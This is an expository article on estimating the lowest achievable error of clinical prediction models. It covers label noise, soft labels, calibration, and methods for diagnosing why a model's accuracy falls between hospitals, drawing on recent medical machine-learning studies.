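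Clinical datasets contain many wrong labels and many ambiguous cases. *Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning of Pathology Foundation Models with Head-Diverse Ensembling* (2026) describes an expert review of 1,789 images of white blood cells on which a model and the recorded label disagreed. The reviewers judged the label wrong in 54.5% of these cases and the model wrong in 34.9%, and found the remaining 10.6% ambiguous. They also checked 1,954 images on which the model and label agreed, and judged 8.0% of them mislabelled and another 6.4% ambiguous. Reviewing only the disagreements would therefore miss the wrong labels that the model had reproduced.

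In other fields, experts often disagree. *LLM-Assisted Label Noise Correction for EEG-Based Sleep Stage Classification* (2026) cites agreement of 72% to 82% between specialists who classify sleep stages from brain recordings.

Some of this disagreement may come from missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors on whether AI answers to health questions met set criteria. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Compared with questions without uncertainty, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high for questions that lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but no higher for questions where the medicine itself was uncertain.

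If the same held for diagnosis, experts would give more similar labels when they had more of the patient's history. However, grading an AI system's answer is a different task from diagnosing a patient, and the missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of that variation was specific to the case, and nothing Borgohain and Mariathas measured predicted it well.

### Noise, bias and variance

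Chen and colleagues split a model's expected error within a group of patients into three parts:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias} + \text{variance}$$

Suppose a developer trains ten models of the same type on ten different samples of records. For a patient whose true risk of sepsis is 80%, nine predict sepsis and one does not.

- **Noise** is the error of the best possible prediction. Here that prediction is sepsis, which is wrong 20% of the time.
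- **Bias** is the error that comes from the typical model differing from the best prediction. Most of the ten models also predict sepsis, so the bias is zero.
- **Variance** is how often a model departs from the majority because of the sample it happened to learn from, which is one time in ten.

The models' average error is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. Simply adding the parts would give 0.30, which is too high because the model that differs from the best prediction is right whenever that prediction is wrong. Chen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the noise by a weight, here 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. The sum is then 0.16 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.26.

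A more flexible model can reduce bias, and more training patients can reduce variance, but only new or better information about each patient can reduce noise. If noise differs between two groups of patients, or between two hospitals, no model can be equally accurate for both unless someone measures more variables or accepts worse predictions for one of them.

Variance is fairly easy to estimate by retraining the model on resampled data and counting how often its predictions change. Noise and bias are much harder to estimate because both depend on the best possible prediction, which nobody knows.

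### Estimating noise from records and outcomes

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, each with a unique record, and half of them develop a complication. Every patient may have had a 50% risk, in which case the Bayes error is 50%. Or the record may completely determine the outcome, but by a rule so intricate that patients with nearly identical records have unrelated outcomes, in which case the Bayes error is zero. The 10,000 outcomes look like coin tosses in both cases, so no calculation could tell them apart.

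Data from more patients would reveal a simple rule, but for any number of patients, some possible rule is too complex to detect. An estimate of the noise may still approach the true value with more data, but nobody can guarantee how quickly without making assumptions about the data. Chen and colleagues cite a 1999 proof of this by Antos, Devroye and Györfi.

It is usually assumed that similar patients have similar risks, which is reasonable, but someone has to decide what counts as similar. Two patients whose records differ in only one column may be almost identical under a distance formula, but if that column records a bone-marrow transplant, a doctor would treat them very differently.

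Estimates of the Bayes error, the lowest achievable error, can disagree badly even on simple data. Chen and colleagues tried three standard methods for bounding it on census records of 32,561 people. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from twelve variables, such as age, education and marital status.

| Method | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance (between the averages of the two income groups) | At most 29% | At most 13% |
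| Bhattacharyya distance (based on the overlap between the two groups) | 0.1% to 4.0% | 0.1% to 2.7% |
| Nearest neighbours (based on the outcomes of the most similar people) | 10% to 19% | 4% to 7% |

The second method implies that a perfect model would be wrong about at most 4% of men, and the third that it would be wrong about at least 10%. They can't both be right, and the ranges for women don't overlap either. Someone whose model had an error of 12% for men would conclude from the second method that it had a lot of room for improvement, and from the third that it might be close to the limit. All three methods give a higher upper bound for men than for women, so they may be better at ranking groups by their lowest achievable error than at measuring that error.

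Chen and colleagues also studied 25,879 adult intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. They trained a model to predict death in hospital from the words in staff notes from the first 48 hours, and it reached an AUROC of 0.81. Its error rate across five self-reported ethnic groups ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 among cancer patients and from 0.05 to 0.20 among heart patients.

The study gives no noise estimate for these patients, so it can't establish whether the outcomes of some groups are inherently less predictable. The groups differed greatly in size. Asian patients made up 2.2% of the total, or about 570 people, and only some of them had cancer, so chance could account for part of the spread. Bias is another possibility, because a model that only counts words may suit one group's notes better than another's.

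Chen and colleagues did find that errors fell as they added training patients, which suggests that variance played some part. They fitted a curve to the error at each training size n:

$$\text{error}(n) = a\,n^{-b} + c$$

The first term shrinks as n grows, so c is the error that would remain with unlimited data. But c combines the noise with the bias of the chosen type of model, so we can't tell from c whether a better model would help. Chen and colleagues add that c is often hard to estimate accurately because the first term dominates at realistic sample sizes.

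### Soft labels

A different approach avoids the patients' records altogether. The formula for the Bayes error needs only each patient's probability η, so Ishida and colleagues propose collecting those probabilities directly and averaging the smaller side of each:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\{\eta_i,\,1-\eta_i\}$$

These probabilities are soft labels. If they are exact, the estimate is correct on average, and with 1,000 patients it has at least a 95% chance of being within about 2.1 percentage points of the truth, however complicated the records are. A hospital could calculate it without sharing any patient data. Ishida and colleagues suggest that doctors' decisions and confidence could serve as the soft labels.

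Nobody knows the exact probabilities, but one substitute is to collect several independent labels for each case and use the share that are positive. With a single recorded outcome per patient, that share is always 0 or 1, so the smaller of the positive and negative shares is always 0. The estimated Bayes error is therefore zero, however unpredictable the outcome is.

Suppose instead that each patient has three independent labels and a true probability of 0.8. All three labels agree 52% of the time, giving an estimated error of 0. They split two to one the other 48% of the time, giving an estimate of one third. The average estimate is 0.48 × 1/3 = 0.16, whereas the true value is 0.20. The table shows how the average estimate improves with more labels.

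| Independent labels per patient | True value 0.20 (η = 0.8) | True value 0.50 (η = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

On average, the estimate is never above the true lowest achievable error, and it falls furthest below it for the most uncertain patients. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that this shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m for clear cases, where m is the number of labels per case, but only to 1/√m for cases where the probability of either label is near 50%. For a collection of 10,000 photographs with about 50 labels each, the paper shows that the shortfall is at most 0.3 percentage points, whereas earlier theory had allowed an error of 56 points.

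For photographs and everyday text, researchers can mostly solve the problem of too few labels by asking many people to label the same example. They can pay 50 people to say whether a picture shows a cat, and one collection of sentence pairs has 100 labels for each pair. But whether a patient dies in hospital is recorded only once, and the admission can't be repeated to see how often the outcome would differ. Several radiologists can read the same X-ray, but the share who report pneumonia estimates the chance that a radiologist will report it, which may differ from the chance that the patient has it. If they all miss the same faint tumour, the estimated lowest error for that X-ray is zero, even though every label is wrong.

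### When the estimate is higher than a real model's error

Soft labels can also make the Bayes error look too high. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs. Its makers searched the web for words such as "frog", shrank the pictures they found, and then had people remove the wrong ones. For a later version, CIFAR-10H, about 50 people labelled each shrunken test picture. Ishida and colleagues used these labels to estimate the Bayes error for two-class versions of the task, such as separating animals from man-made objects. An image model called Vision Transformer already had a lower error than the estimate, which should be impossible if the estimate were right. In the version of the task that Ushio and colleagues discuss, the model's error was only 0.05%.

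The model's error was below the estimate, and different labelling processes explain this better than overfitting to the test pictures does. Ishida and colleagues suspected overfitting first, but the error stayed below the estimate on a fresh set. The original labels came from searches for full-size pictures, whereas the later labellers saw only the blurry versions and were less sure. When Ishida and colleagues marked the model against the later labels, its error was about equal to the estimate or slightly above it. The estimate was therefore reasonable for predicting what people would say about a blurry picture, but much too high for the original task.

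The same mistake is easy to make with medical images. Someone reading a public X-ray usually has less information than the radiologist who wrote the report, because most public collections have a much lower resolution than the hospital originals and the radiologist may also have known the patient's history and seen earlier X-rays. The two radiologists in Rafferty and Rajan's study disagreed on 47 of the 240 images. In 40 of these, one accepted the recorded disease while the other saw nothing wrong or could not tell whether the disease was there, which Rafferty and Rajan attribute to image quality. Soft labels from such readings would overstate how uncertain the diagnosis had been in the hospital.

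### Why calibration is not enough

Ushio and colleagues show that the estimated Bayes error can be completely wrong even when the soft labels are calibrated. Calibration means that among patients with a stated risk of 30%, for example, about 30% have the outcome. Suppose half of the patients in a clinic have a broken wrist, and every break is obvious on the X-ray, so the Bayes error is zero. If someone gives every patient a 50% probability without looking at the X-rays, those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, because half of the patients do have a break, but the estimated Bayes error is 50%.

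Calibrated probabilities can be correct for a group while hiding differences within it. To rule this out, Ushio and colleagues assume that the soft labels place patients in the correct order of true risk, even if the numbers themselves are wrong. They also need one label per patient that reflects the true probability. Isotonic calibration then works as follows:

1. Sort the patients by soft label, from lowest to highest.
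2. Find the sequence of probabilities that never decreases and is closest to the recorded outcomes.
3. Use those probabilities in the formula for the Bayes error.

Suppose a doctor ranks six patients from lowest to highest risk, and their outcomes are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth outcomes are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, which gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The estimated Bayes error is (0.5 + 0.5)/6, or about 17%. The estimate would be the same whether the doctor's stated risks ran from 1% to 6% or from 40% to 90%.

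Six patients are far too few. The guaranteed maximum error shrinks mainly with the cube root of the number of patients, so halving it takes about eight times as many. If the soft labels also contain random errors that disturb the order, the guarantee includes an extra error that more patients do not remove.

Isotonic calibration brought the Bayes error estimate for CIFAR-10H, a dataset of photographs, down to a plausible level. Ushio and colleagues also checked the method by replacing a known share of labels with random ones. If the true Bayes error is 10% and coin tosses replace a fifth of the labels, the true error should rise to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%, and a good estimate should rise with it. Isotonic calibration was among the best methods on most of the six datasets, but none of them was clinical.

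### Can doctors' confidence serve as a soft label?

Ushio and colleagues give a doctor's subjective confidence as an example of an imperfect soft label. Isotonic calibration would correct the estimates of a doctor who is consistently too cautious or too bold, because those estimates still rank patients in the right order. Pooling estimates from several doctors can put patients in the wrong order, for example when a cautious doctor gives one patient 60% and a bolder colleague gives a lower-risk patient 80%.

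Separate calibration for each doctor would solve this if doctors differed only in boldness. In the HealthBench data, they seem to differ in less regular ways. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven doctors with unusual grading patterns, the overall rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The doctors mostly disagreed case by case, and isotonic calibration cannot correct that. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) say in a follow-up paper, *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, that their theory does not cover errors that vary arbitrarily from one case to another.

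A doctor who has seen a patient's mottled skin may be almost certain of sepsis when blood tests alone would leave the diagnosis uncertain. If a model receives only the blood tests, using the doctor's confidence to estimate the Bayes error would make it look lower than it is for the model. To avoid this, the doctor would have to judge from exactly the inputs the model receives.

Treatment can also disturb the order, because early antibiotics may leave the patients doctors worried about most with fewer cases of shock than the others. Doctors could judge the untreated risk perfectly and still not match the order of the recorded outcomes.

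The last requirement is a label that does not depend on the doctor's opinion. Peer review is a useful comparison because reviewers give a score and a confidence, and a chair then makes the decision. Ishida and colleagues used such data to estimate a Bayes error of 6.8% to 9.6% for decisions at a machine-learning conference between 2017 and 2023. But chairs generally see the scores before deciding, so the estimate partly measures how closely they follow the reviewers. Similarly, if the same doctor supplies both the confidence and the diagnosis, a low estimate may show only that the doctor is consistent.

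A single doctor's confidence might come close to meeting these conditions for a diagnosis that a later test can confirm, such as a tumour that goes to biopsy. It seems much less suitable for sepsis, where the definition is disputed and treatment starts early.

### The best possible AUROC

The Bayes error is also a poor guide when an outcome is rare. Suppose 90% of patients have a 1% risk of sepsis and the other 10% have a 30% risk. No patient's risk is above 50%, so the model with the lowest error never predicts sepsis. Its error is 3.9%, the overall sepsis rate. Knowing each patient's risk therefore doesn't reduce the error, but a nurse would still want to know which patients have the 30% risk.

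The highest possible AUROC is more informative here, because it depends only on ranking. Ushio and colleagues show in their 2026 paper how to estimate it from soft labels:

$$\text{AUROC}^* = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\min\{\eta(1-\eta'),\,\eta'(1-\eta)\}\right]}{2\theta(1-\theta)}$$

Here η and η′ are the risks of two randomly chosen patients, and θ is the overall rate of the outcome. The best ranking puts the patient with the higher risk first. This ranking is wrong when that patient stays well and the other becomes ill, and the formula subtracts the share of pairs in which this happens. In the example, the highest possible AUROC is 0.85, even for a model that outputs every patient's exact risk. A sepsis model with an AUROC of 0.85 could therefore be the best possible in one hospital but well below the best possible in another.

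The method again uses isotonic calibration, so it needs soft labels in roughly the right order and one true label per patient. Ushio and colleagues tested it on simulated data with an outcome rate of 20%, and the estimates were close to the known answer. Estimates from the uncalibrated soft labels had much larger errors. Their experiments on real data again covered photographs, text and peer review.

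Rare outcomes make the estimate less certain, because few patients have them and the formula divides by θ(1 − θ), where θ is the outcome rate. With imperfect soft labels, the guaranteed limit on the estimate's error is nearly nine times as wide at an outcome rate of 3% as at 50%. The actual error may be far smaller than this limit, but a hospital with a sepsis rate of 3% would need many more patients to get the same guarantee as at 50%.

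## Working out why a model's accuracy fell

Suppose a sepsis model is wrong about 10% of patients at Hospital A and 16% at Hospital B. Nobody can measure the lowest achievable error at either hospital with much confidence, so the rise alone does not show that the model has a fault. At least three quite different causes could explain the rise.

At Hospital A, a quarter of the patients are hard to predict, perhaps because they have several illnesses at once. The model is wrong for 25% of the hard patients and 5% of the easy ones, so its overall error rate is 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% = 10%.

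| Cause | What is different at Hospital B | Error at B | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Harder patients | Hard patients make up 55% of the total | 0.55 × 25% + 0.45 × 5% = 16% | Keep the model, or record more about hard patients |
| (b) Wrong labels | Mistakes in the records flip 7.5% of labels at random | 0.925 × 10% + 0.075 × 90% = 16% | Correct the labels |
| (c) New treatment | Doctors give many hard patients a new drug that suppresses the immune system, and the error on hard patients rises to 49% | 0.25 × 49% + 0.75 × 5% = 16% | Retrain on recent patients, with the drug as an input |

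In case (b), a flipped label makes a correct prediction look wrong and a wrong one look correct. The model's true error is still 10%, so replacing it would not fix the problem, which is in the labels. In case (c), a hospital that kept the model would be relying on predictions that are close to chance for its sickest patients.

If both hospitals record severity, the causes are easy to separate. The error is 5% on easy patients and 25% on hard patients in case (a), 12% and 29% in case (b), and 5% and 49% in case (c).

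### When severity is not in the record

Now suppose that neither hospital records severity and that nothing in the record hints at it. Take a group of patients with identical records x, for whom the model predicts no sepsis. At Hospital A, a quarter of them are hard patients and 10% develop sepsis. At Hospital B, in case (a), 55% are hard patients and 16% develop sepsis. Write S for severity:

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_{s}P(Y\mid X,S=s)\,P(S=s\mid X)$$

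The risk at each level of severity, P(Y|X,S), is the same at both hospitals, and only the mix of severities differs. But an analyst who has only X and Y would see concept shift, because patients with the same records have a higher risk at B.

Cases (b) and (c) also raise the recorded sepsis rate in this group to 16%. The three versions of Hospital B would then produce data with exactly the same distribution, so no statistical method could tell them apart, however many patients the data included. Someone would have to know that B takes transfers from smaller hospitals, that its coders are behind with their work, or that its doctors have started using the drug.

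### Adjusting for case mix

Clinical statisticians have long adjusted for cause (a), which they call a difference in case mix. They usually reweight one hospital's patients to resemble the other's. In the example, each hard patient at A gets a weight of 0.55/0.25 = 2.2 and each easy patient a weight of 0.45/0.75 = 0.6. The reweighted error at A is 16%, so case mix explains the whole rise. In cases (b) and (c) the mix has not changed, so every weight is 1 and reweighting explains none of the six-point rise.

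de Jong, Hoogland and colleagues, in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the interpretation of predictive performance*, propose this kind of adjustment for the AUROC. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes a different check, which uses the AUROC a model would have among the new patients if all its predicted risks were correct. Suppose a model scores 0.80 at A and 0.70 at B, and this benchmark is 0.74 at B. Then 0.06 of the fall comes from B's patients being harder to rank, and 0.04 from the model's risks being wrong there.

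Reweighting can also help to build a model. In *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) start with a large set of older records and a smaller set of newer ones that resemble the patients the model will meet. They estimate how likely each older patient would be to appear in the newer set, and give the least likely ones less weight in training. No patient counts as more than one patient, because that would make the dataset seem larger than it is.

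They tried this on 166,394 Swedish heart-attack patients, of whom 351 had a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days of discharge. They created the shifts by splitting the patients by age, and judged the models mainly by the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. When the two age ranges overlapped and there were only 20,000 newer patients, the reweighted model had a slope of 0.98, the best of the methods compared. With 73,660 newer patients, its slope was 0.92, and a model trained on the newer patients alone did slightly better, at 0.95.

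Reweighting cannot supply information about a kind of patient the older data never contained. When the age ranges did not overlap at all, the weights of patients in the older data fell almost to zero, so the reweighted model was effectively trained on the newer patients alone. With 20,000 newer patients, its slope was 0.77.

Elayan and colleagues recommend always using the method because, they say, it doesn't harm performance when there is no shift. However, their result with 73,660 newer patients suggests that it sometimes harms performance slightly. The method also assumes that P(Y|X) stays fixed, so it doesn't correct for the effect of a new treatment.

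The way in which a model fails can give a further clue. van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, distinguishes prognosis from diagnosis:

- **Prognosis** usually predicts an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. A different case mix is then a covariate shift. Correct risks stay correct, but the AUROC can change.
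- **Diagnosis** usually infers a cause from its effects, such as a current heart attack from chest pain. A different case mix is then a label shift. The AUROC stays the same, but the predicted risks become wrong.

If a prognostic model's AUROC falls while its predicted risks remain accurate, a change in case mix is a likely explanation. If the predicted risks become inaccurate, something else has probably changed. If neither the AUROC nor the accuracy of the predicted risks changes, the new hospital may have been too similar to the old one to test the model.

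Van Amsterdam checked this against 1,170 published tests of cardiovascular models on new patients. The AUROC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts, but only 16 of the tests involved diagnostic models. The rule is also hard to apply to sepsis models, because they typically use both causes of sepsis, such as age, and effects, such as a raised lactate.

### Splitting the change between inputs and outcomes

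Case-mix adjustment needs patients at both hospitals who resemble each other. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, build this requirement into their method. They define a shared population, S, made up mostly of the kinds of patients who are common at both hospitals:

$$s(x)\propto\frac{p_A(x)\,p_B(x)}{p_A(x)+p_B(x)}$$

Write R_A(x) and R_B(x) for the model's average error at each hospital on patients with record x. The rise in error then splits into three parts:

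$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_A]-\mathbb{E}_A[R_A]}_{\text{inputs, A to shared}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_B-R_A]}_{P(Y\mid X)}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_B[R_B]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_B]}_{\text{inputs, shared to B}}$$

The first part of the drop is large when B has more of the patients who were already hard to predict at A, and reweighting the training data may help. The second part is large when accuracy differs between the hospitals for the same kinds of patients, and the developer then needs new labels from B or a variable that the record lacks. The third part is large when B has kinds of patients who were rare or absent at A, so the developer needs data on them.

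In practice, a classifier is trained to predict which hospital each patient came from, and patients it can't classify confidently get the most weight in the shared population. This method doesn't require specifying the distributions p_A and p_B.

In case (a), the shared population has 38% hard patients and an error of 12.6%. The method gives these results for the six-point rise:

| Case | Inputs, A to shared | P(Y\|X) | Inputs, shared to B |
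|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Harder patients, severity recorded | 2.6 | 0 | 3.4 |
| (a) Harder patients, severity not recorded | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| (b) Wrong labels | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| (c) New treatment | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The method works as intended in the first row, but the other three rows are identical. The division between the two input columns also depends on the choice of shared population, and Cai and colleagues say it can be somewhat arbitrary.

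They use US census data to show the effect of a missing variable. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without information about education, then tested it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and the method attributed much of the loss to a change in P(Y|X). When they retrained the model on West Virginia data with education included, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

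Cai and colleagues had removed the education variable themselves, so they knew what to put back. An analyst facing a real P(Y|X) shift would have to work out which variable is missing, and they suggest using domain knowledge to do this. Most people could guess that education affects employment, but fewer could guess which unrecorded fact about an intensive-care patient matters.

### Attribution over a causal diagram

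A result that says only "P(Y|X) changed" leaves many possible causes. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, get a more detailed answer by starting from a causal diagram, a graph whose arrows state which variables influence which. The diagram breaks the data into separate mechanisms, such as the distribution of age, or the distribution of vital signs given age. The method then works as follows:

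1. Take a set of mechanisms and imagine that only these switch to Hospital B's version.
2. Estimate the model's error in that imaginary population by reweighting A's patients.
3. Repeat this for every possible set of mechanisms.
4. Give each mechanism its average contribution across all the orders in which the mechanisms could switch, which is known as its Shapley value.

If causes (a) and (c) occur together, hard patients become 55% of the total and the error on them rises to 49%, so the overall error is 0.55 × 49% + 0.45 × 5% = 29.2%. Either change alone adds 6 percentage points, but together they add 19.2, because the new treatment raises the overall error more when there are more hard patients. Each change adds 6 points if it is counted first and 13.2 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 9.6.

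The explanation for a fall in accuracy depends on the causal diagram. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a simple model's error changes by exactly the same amount whether X causes Y and the average of X has shifted, or Y causes X and the average of Y has shifted. The error changes because of the inputs in the first case and because of the outcome in the second. Data alone generally can't determine the direction of causation, so someone who knows the subject has to specify it.

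Zhang and colleagues tested the method on predictions of death in intensive care, using the eICU database of US hospitals. They trained a model on four Midwestern hospitals and tested it on 250 patients from four Southern ones. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, worsened by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. When they added older patients to the training data, the loss of performance shrank by 36.6%.

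The method was right about age, but the researchers had removed older patients from the Midwestern data to create a shift they could recognise. Nobody knows whether it divided the other 70% correctly. The diagram came partly from earlier work that used software to infer causes from the same database.

The method also assumes that every variable in the diagram is in the data, that the mechanisms change independently, and that every kind of patient at B also exists at A. The first assumption fails when severity is not recorded. If the diagram is incorrect, the result may still be useful, but it can attribute one change to several mechanisms.

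### One hidden variable can move everything

So far, severity has affected only the outcome. An unrecorded variable that affects both the inputs and the outcome is a hidden confounder. Suppose 80% of frail patients arrive by ambulance, compared with 30% of other patients, and 40% of frail patients have a serious complication, compared with 10% of others. Frailty is not recorded, and B has more frail patients than A.

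| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Frail (not recorded) | 20% | 50% |
| Arrived by ambulance, P(X) | 40% | 55% |
| Had a complication, P(Y) | 16% | 25% |
| Complication among ambulance arrivals, P(Y\|X) | 22% | 32% |
| Ambulance arrival among those with a complication, P(X\|Y) | 55% | 70% |

An analyst without the first row would find covariate shift, a change in the outcome rate and concept shift, and might look for three causes. A doctor who had worked at both hospitals might say that B's patients are frailer, which explains every row.

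Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) state this result in general form in *When Shift Happens*. If a hidden variable U influences both X and Y, a shift in P(U) alone can change P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) together. Only the way X and Y depend on U stays fixed, and nobody can check that without observing U. This undermines methods that assume either P(Y|X) or P(X|Y) is stable. Van Amsterdam reaches the same conclusion for clinical models that predict an outcome from a sign that shares a cause with it, such as lung cancer from yellow fingers.

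To see whether this happens in practice, Reddy and colleagues measured all four shifts in eight public datasets, including ones on hospital readmission, diabetes and high blood pressure. They found all four in every dataset and concluded that hidden confounding was present. Their conclusion doesn't follow, because several unrelated changes could produce the same pattern.

Some of the measurements also can't be right. Each shift is measured by mutual information, which is how much the data can tell us about which setting a patient came from. For readmission, the reported values are 0.097 for P(X), 0.068 for P(Y), 0.107 for P(X|Y) and 2.032 for P(Y|X). By the rules of probability, the values for P(X) and P(Y|X) must have the same total as those for P(Y) and P(X|Y), but the totals are 2.129 and 0.175. If the other three values are correct, the shift in P(Y|X) is about 0.08. The mathematical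 result does not depend on these estimates, but they are poor evidence of how common or how large such shifts are.

A partial remedy is to add proxies, recorded variables that carry information about the hidden one. For frailty, these might include use of a walking aid or a recent fall. In simulations by Reddy and colleagues, each added proxy reduced the apparent concept shift, but they argue that no finite set of proxies removes the ambiguity completely. They asked GPT-4o to suggest possible hidden confounders in the real datasets. A hospital could ask its staff instead.

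### Outcomes known only for some patients

All of these methods require knowing which predictions were wrong. For many conditions, a hospital learns this only if a doctor orders a test, and this selective testing alone can produce the same rise in error.

Suppose Hospital B has the same mix of patients as Hospital A, and the model is just as accurate there. Doctors at B test 55% of hard patients and 15% of easy ones. Hard patients then make up 55% of those with a known outcome, so the measured error is 16% although the true error is 10%. To correct this, an analyst can count each tested hard patient about 1.8 times (1/0.55) and each tested easy patient about 6.7 times (1/0.15).

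Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine this correction with case-mix adjustment to predict a model's error at a new hospital before anyone installs it. They assume that A knows the outcome only for tested patients and that B has no outcomes yet:

$$\text{error at B}=\mathbb{E}_A\!\left[\frac{p_B(X)}{p_A(X)}\times\frac{D}{\pi_A(X)}\times L\right]$$

Here L is the model's error on a patient, D is 1 if A tested the patient and 0 if not, and π_A(X) is the probability that A would test a patient with record X. The first fraction adjusts for case mix and the second for selective testing. Multiplying two estimated weights makes the result unstable, so Ulichney and Coston add a second model that predicts the error from the record. This reduces the harm from mistakes in the weights.

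They tried the method on the eICU database, using one hospital as A and, as B, three others whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. With simulated outcomes, for which they knew the true error, their estimate was less biased at all three hospitals than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems.

They then used real outcomes, such as a raised level of BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. At two of the three hospitals, the method predicted a much higher error for BNP than an estimate that ignored the difference in case mix did. Nobody can check which was more accurate, because the untested patients have no BNP result.

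The method relies on two assumptions that cannot be tested directly from the data. One is that P(Y|X) is the same at both hospitals, which rules out cause (c) from the start. The other is that the record contains everything that affects both the doctors' decision to test and the outcome, which is unlikely when doctors react to signs that nobody writes down. In simulations that broke either assumption, every method Ulichney and Coston compared became more biased as the violation grew.

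### When hospitals label patients differently

In case (b) the wrong labels were random. Hospitals can also differ in a consistent direction, for example when one uses a broader definition of sepsis. Ianatchkova (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, defines annotation shift as a change in the probability of a recorded label given the patient's true condition:

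$$P(Y_{\text{label}}\mid Y_{\text{true}})$$

The true condition is usually unknown, so her test relies on an indirect sign. She trains one model at each hospital and tests both models at both hospitals. If B labels milder cases as positive than A does, A's model will predict too few positives at B, and B's model will predict too many at A. A general drop in accuracy in both directions would not produce these opposite errors.

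Ianatchkova tested this on hip X-rays graded for arthritis. The first version of the data counted grade 2 and above as positive, and the second counted grade 1 and above. She measured the share of predictions that were too high minus the share that were too low. For the model trained on the first version, this difference was 0.12 on that version and −0.02 on the second. For the model trained on the second version, it was 0.18 on the first. These two results differ from 0.12 in opposite directions, as expected. Removing most of the healthy hips, or blurring the images, did not produce opposite changes.

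This was an easy test, because both versions used the same X-rays. Two real hospitals would also differ in their patients and equipment, and in her simulations a change in how the disease appeared in the data partly reproduced the pattern. Random mistakes have no direction, so the test would probably miss cause (b). A more reliable check for (b) is to have experts review a random sample of charts. Among 200 charts, they should find about 15 flipped labels under (b) and hardly any under the other two causes.

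### Comparing the old model with a new one

A hospital can find out whether retraining would help without knowing the Bayes error. Any model's error at Hospital B is the Bayes error there, β_B, plus an avoidable excess. If an old model and a newly trained one make predictions for the same patients, β_B cancels:

$$\text{error}_B(\text{old})-\text{error}_B(\text{new})=\text{excess}_B(\text{old})-\text{excess}_B(\text{new})$$

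In cases (a) and (b), if the old model was already about as good as possible, a new one would also have an error of 16%. In case (c), suppose a model trained on recent patients brings the error on hard patients back to 25%. Its overall error is then 10%, against 16% for the old model, so retraining is worthwhile. Random label errors don't create a difference between the two models' errors, but they shrink a real one. If 7.5% of labels were also wrong in case (c), the six-point difference would be measured as 5.1 points.

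The comparison doesn't separate (a) from (b), but neither requires retraining. The comparison also needs enough recent patients with known outcomes to train a good model. With too few, the new model may do worse than the old one even when the old one is out of date.

Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, applied this kind of test to claims from more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They tested 242 outcomes, including new diagnoses, abnormal laboratory results and procedures, in different years from 2015 to 2020, for a total of 1,010 tasks. For each task, they trained one model on the previous year's data and one on the current year's, then compared their AUROCs on current-year patients not used to train either model. They counted a shift only if the newer model's AUROC was higher by more than 0.01 and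 the difference was statistically significant.

They found a shift in 98 tasks (9.7%), 62 of them in 2020, the first year of COVID-19. The more common test, which checks whether the old model does worse this year than last year, flagged 72 tasks. For 35 of these, a new model was not clearly better, so the fall may have been noise. The test also missed 61 of the 98 shifts. For example, a model from 2019 predicted colonoscopies better in 2020 than it had in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 data did better still.

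Ji and colleagues also report that 93.0% of tasks had a shift in at least some sub-population. This figure probably overstates the problem, because their sub-populations can depend on the outcome as well as the inputs. Two models trained on different samples always give slightly different predictions. If we select patients who became ill and were given a higher risk by the new model than by the old one, along with patients who stayed well and were given a lower risk, the new model will look better even if nothing has changed. Testing on unseen patients does not remove this effect.

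The test shows that a new model would do better, but not why. To find the reasons, Ji and colleagues examined individual cases, including one involving eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. Between 2017 and 2018, most laboratories switched to a different formula and recorded the results under a new name. A model that predicted low results under the old name seemed to make many false predictions, because the results of patients with poor kidney function were now recorded under another name. When Ji and colleagues combined all six versions of eGFR into one outcome, the models from 2017 and 2018 both had an AUROC of about 0.91.

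In another case, the share of heart failure patients who had an inpatient consultation within three months fell from 7.5% to 1.8% in 2019. Ji and colleagues trace the fall to a change in payment rather than an improvement in patients' health. Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people, had stopped paying for these consultations.

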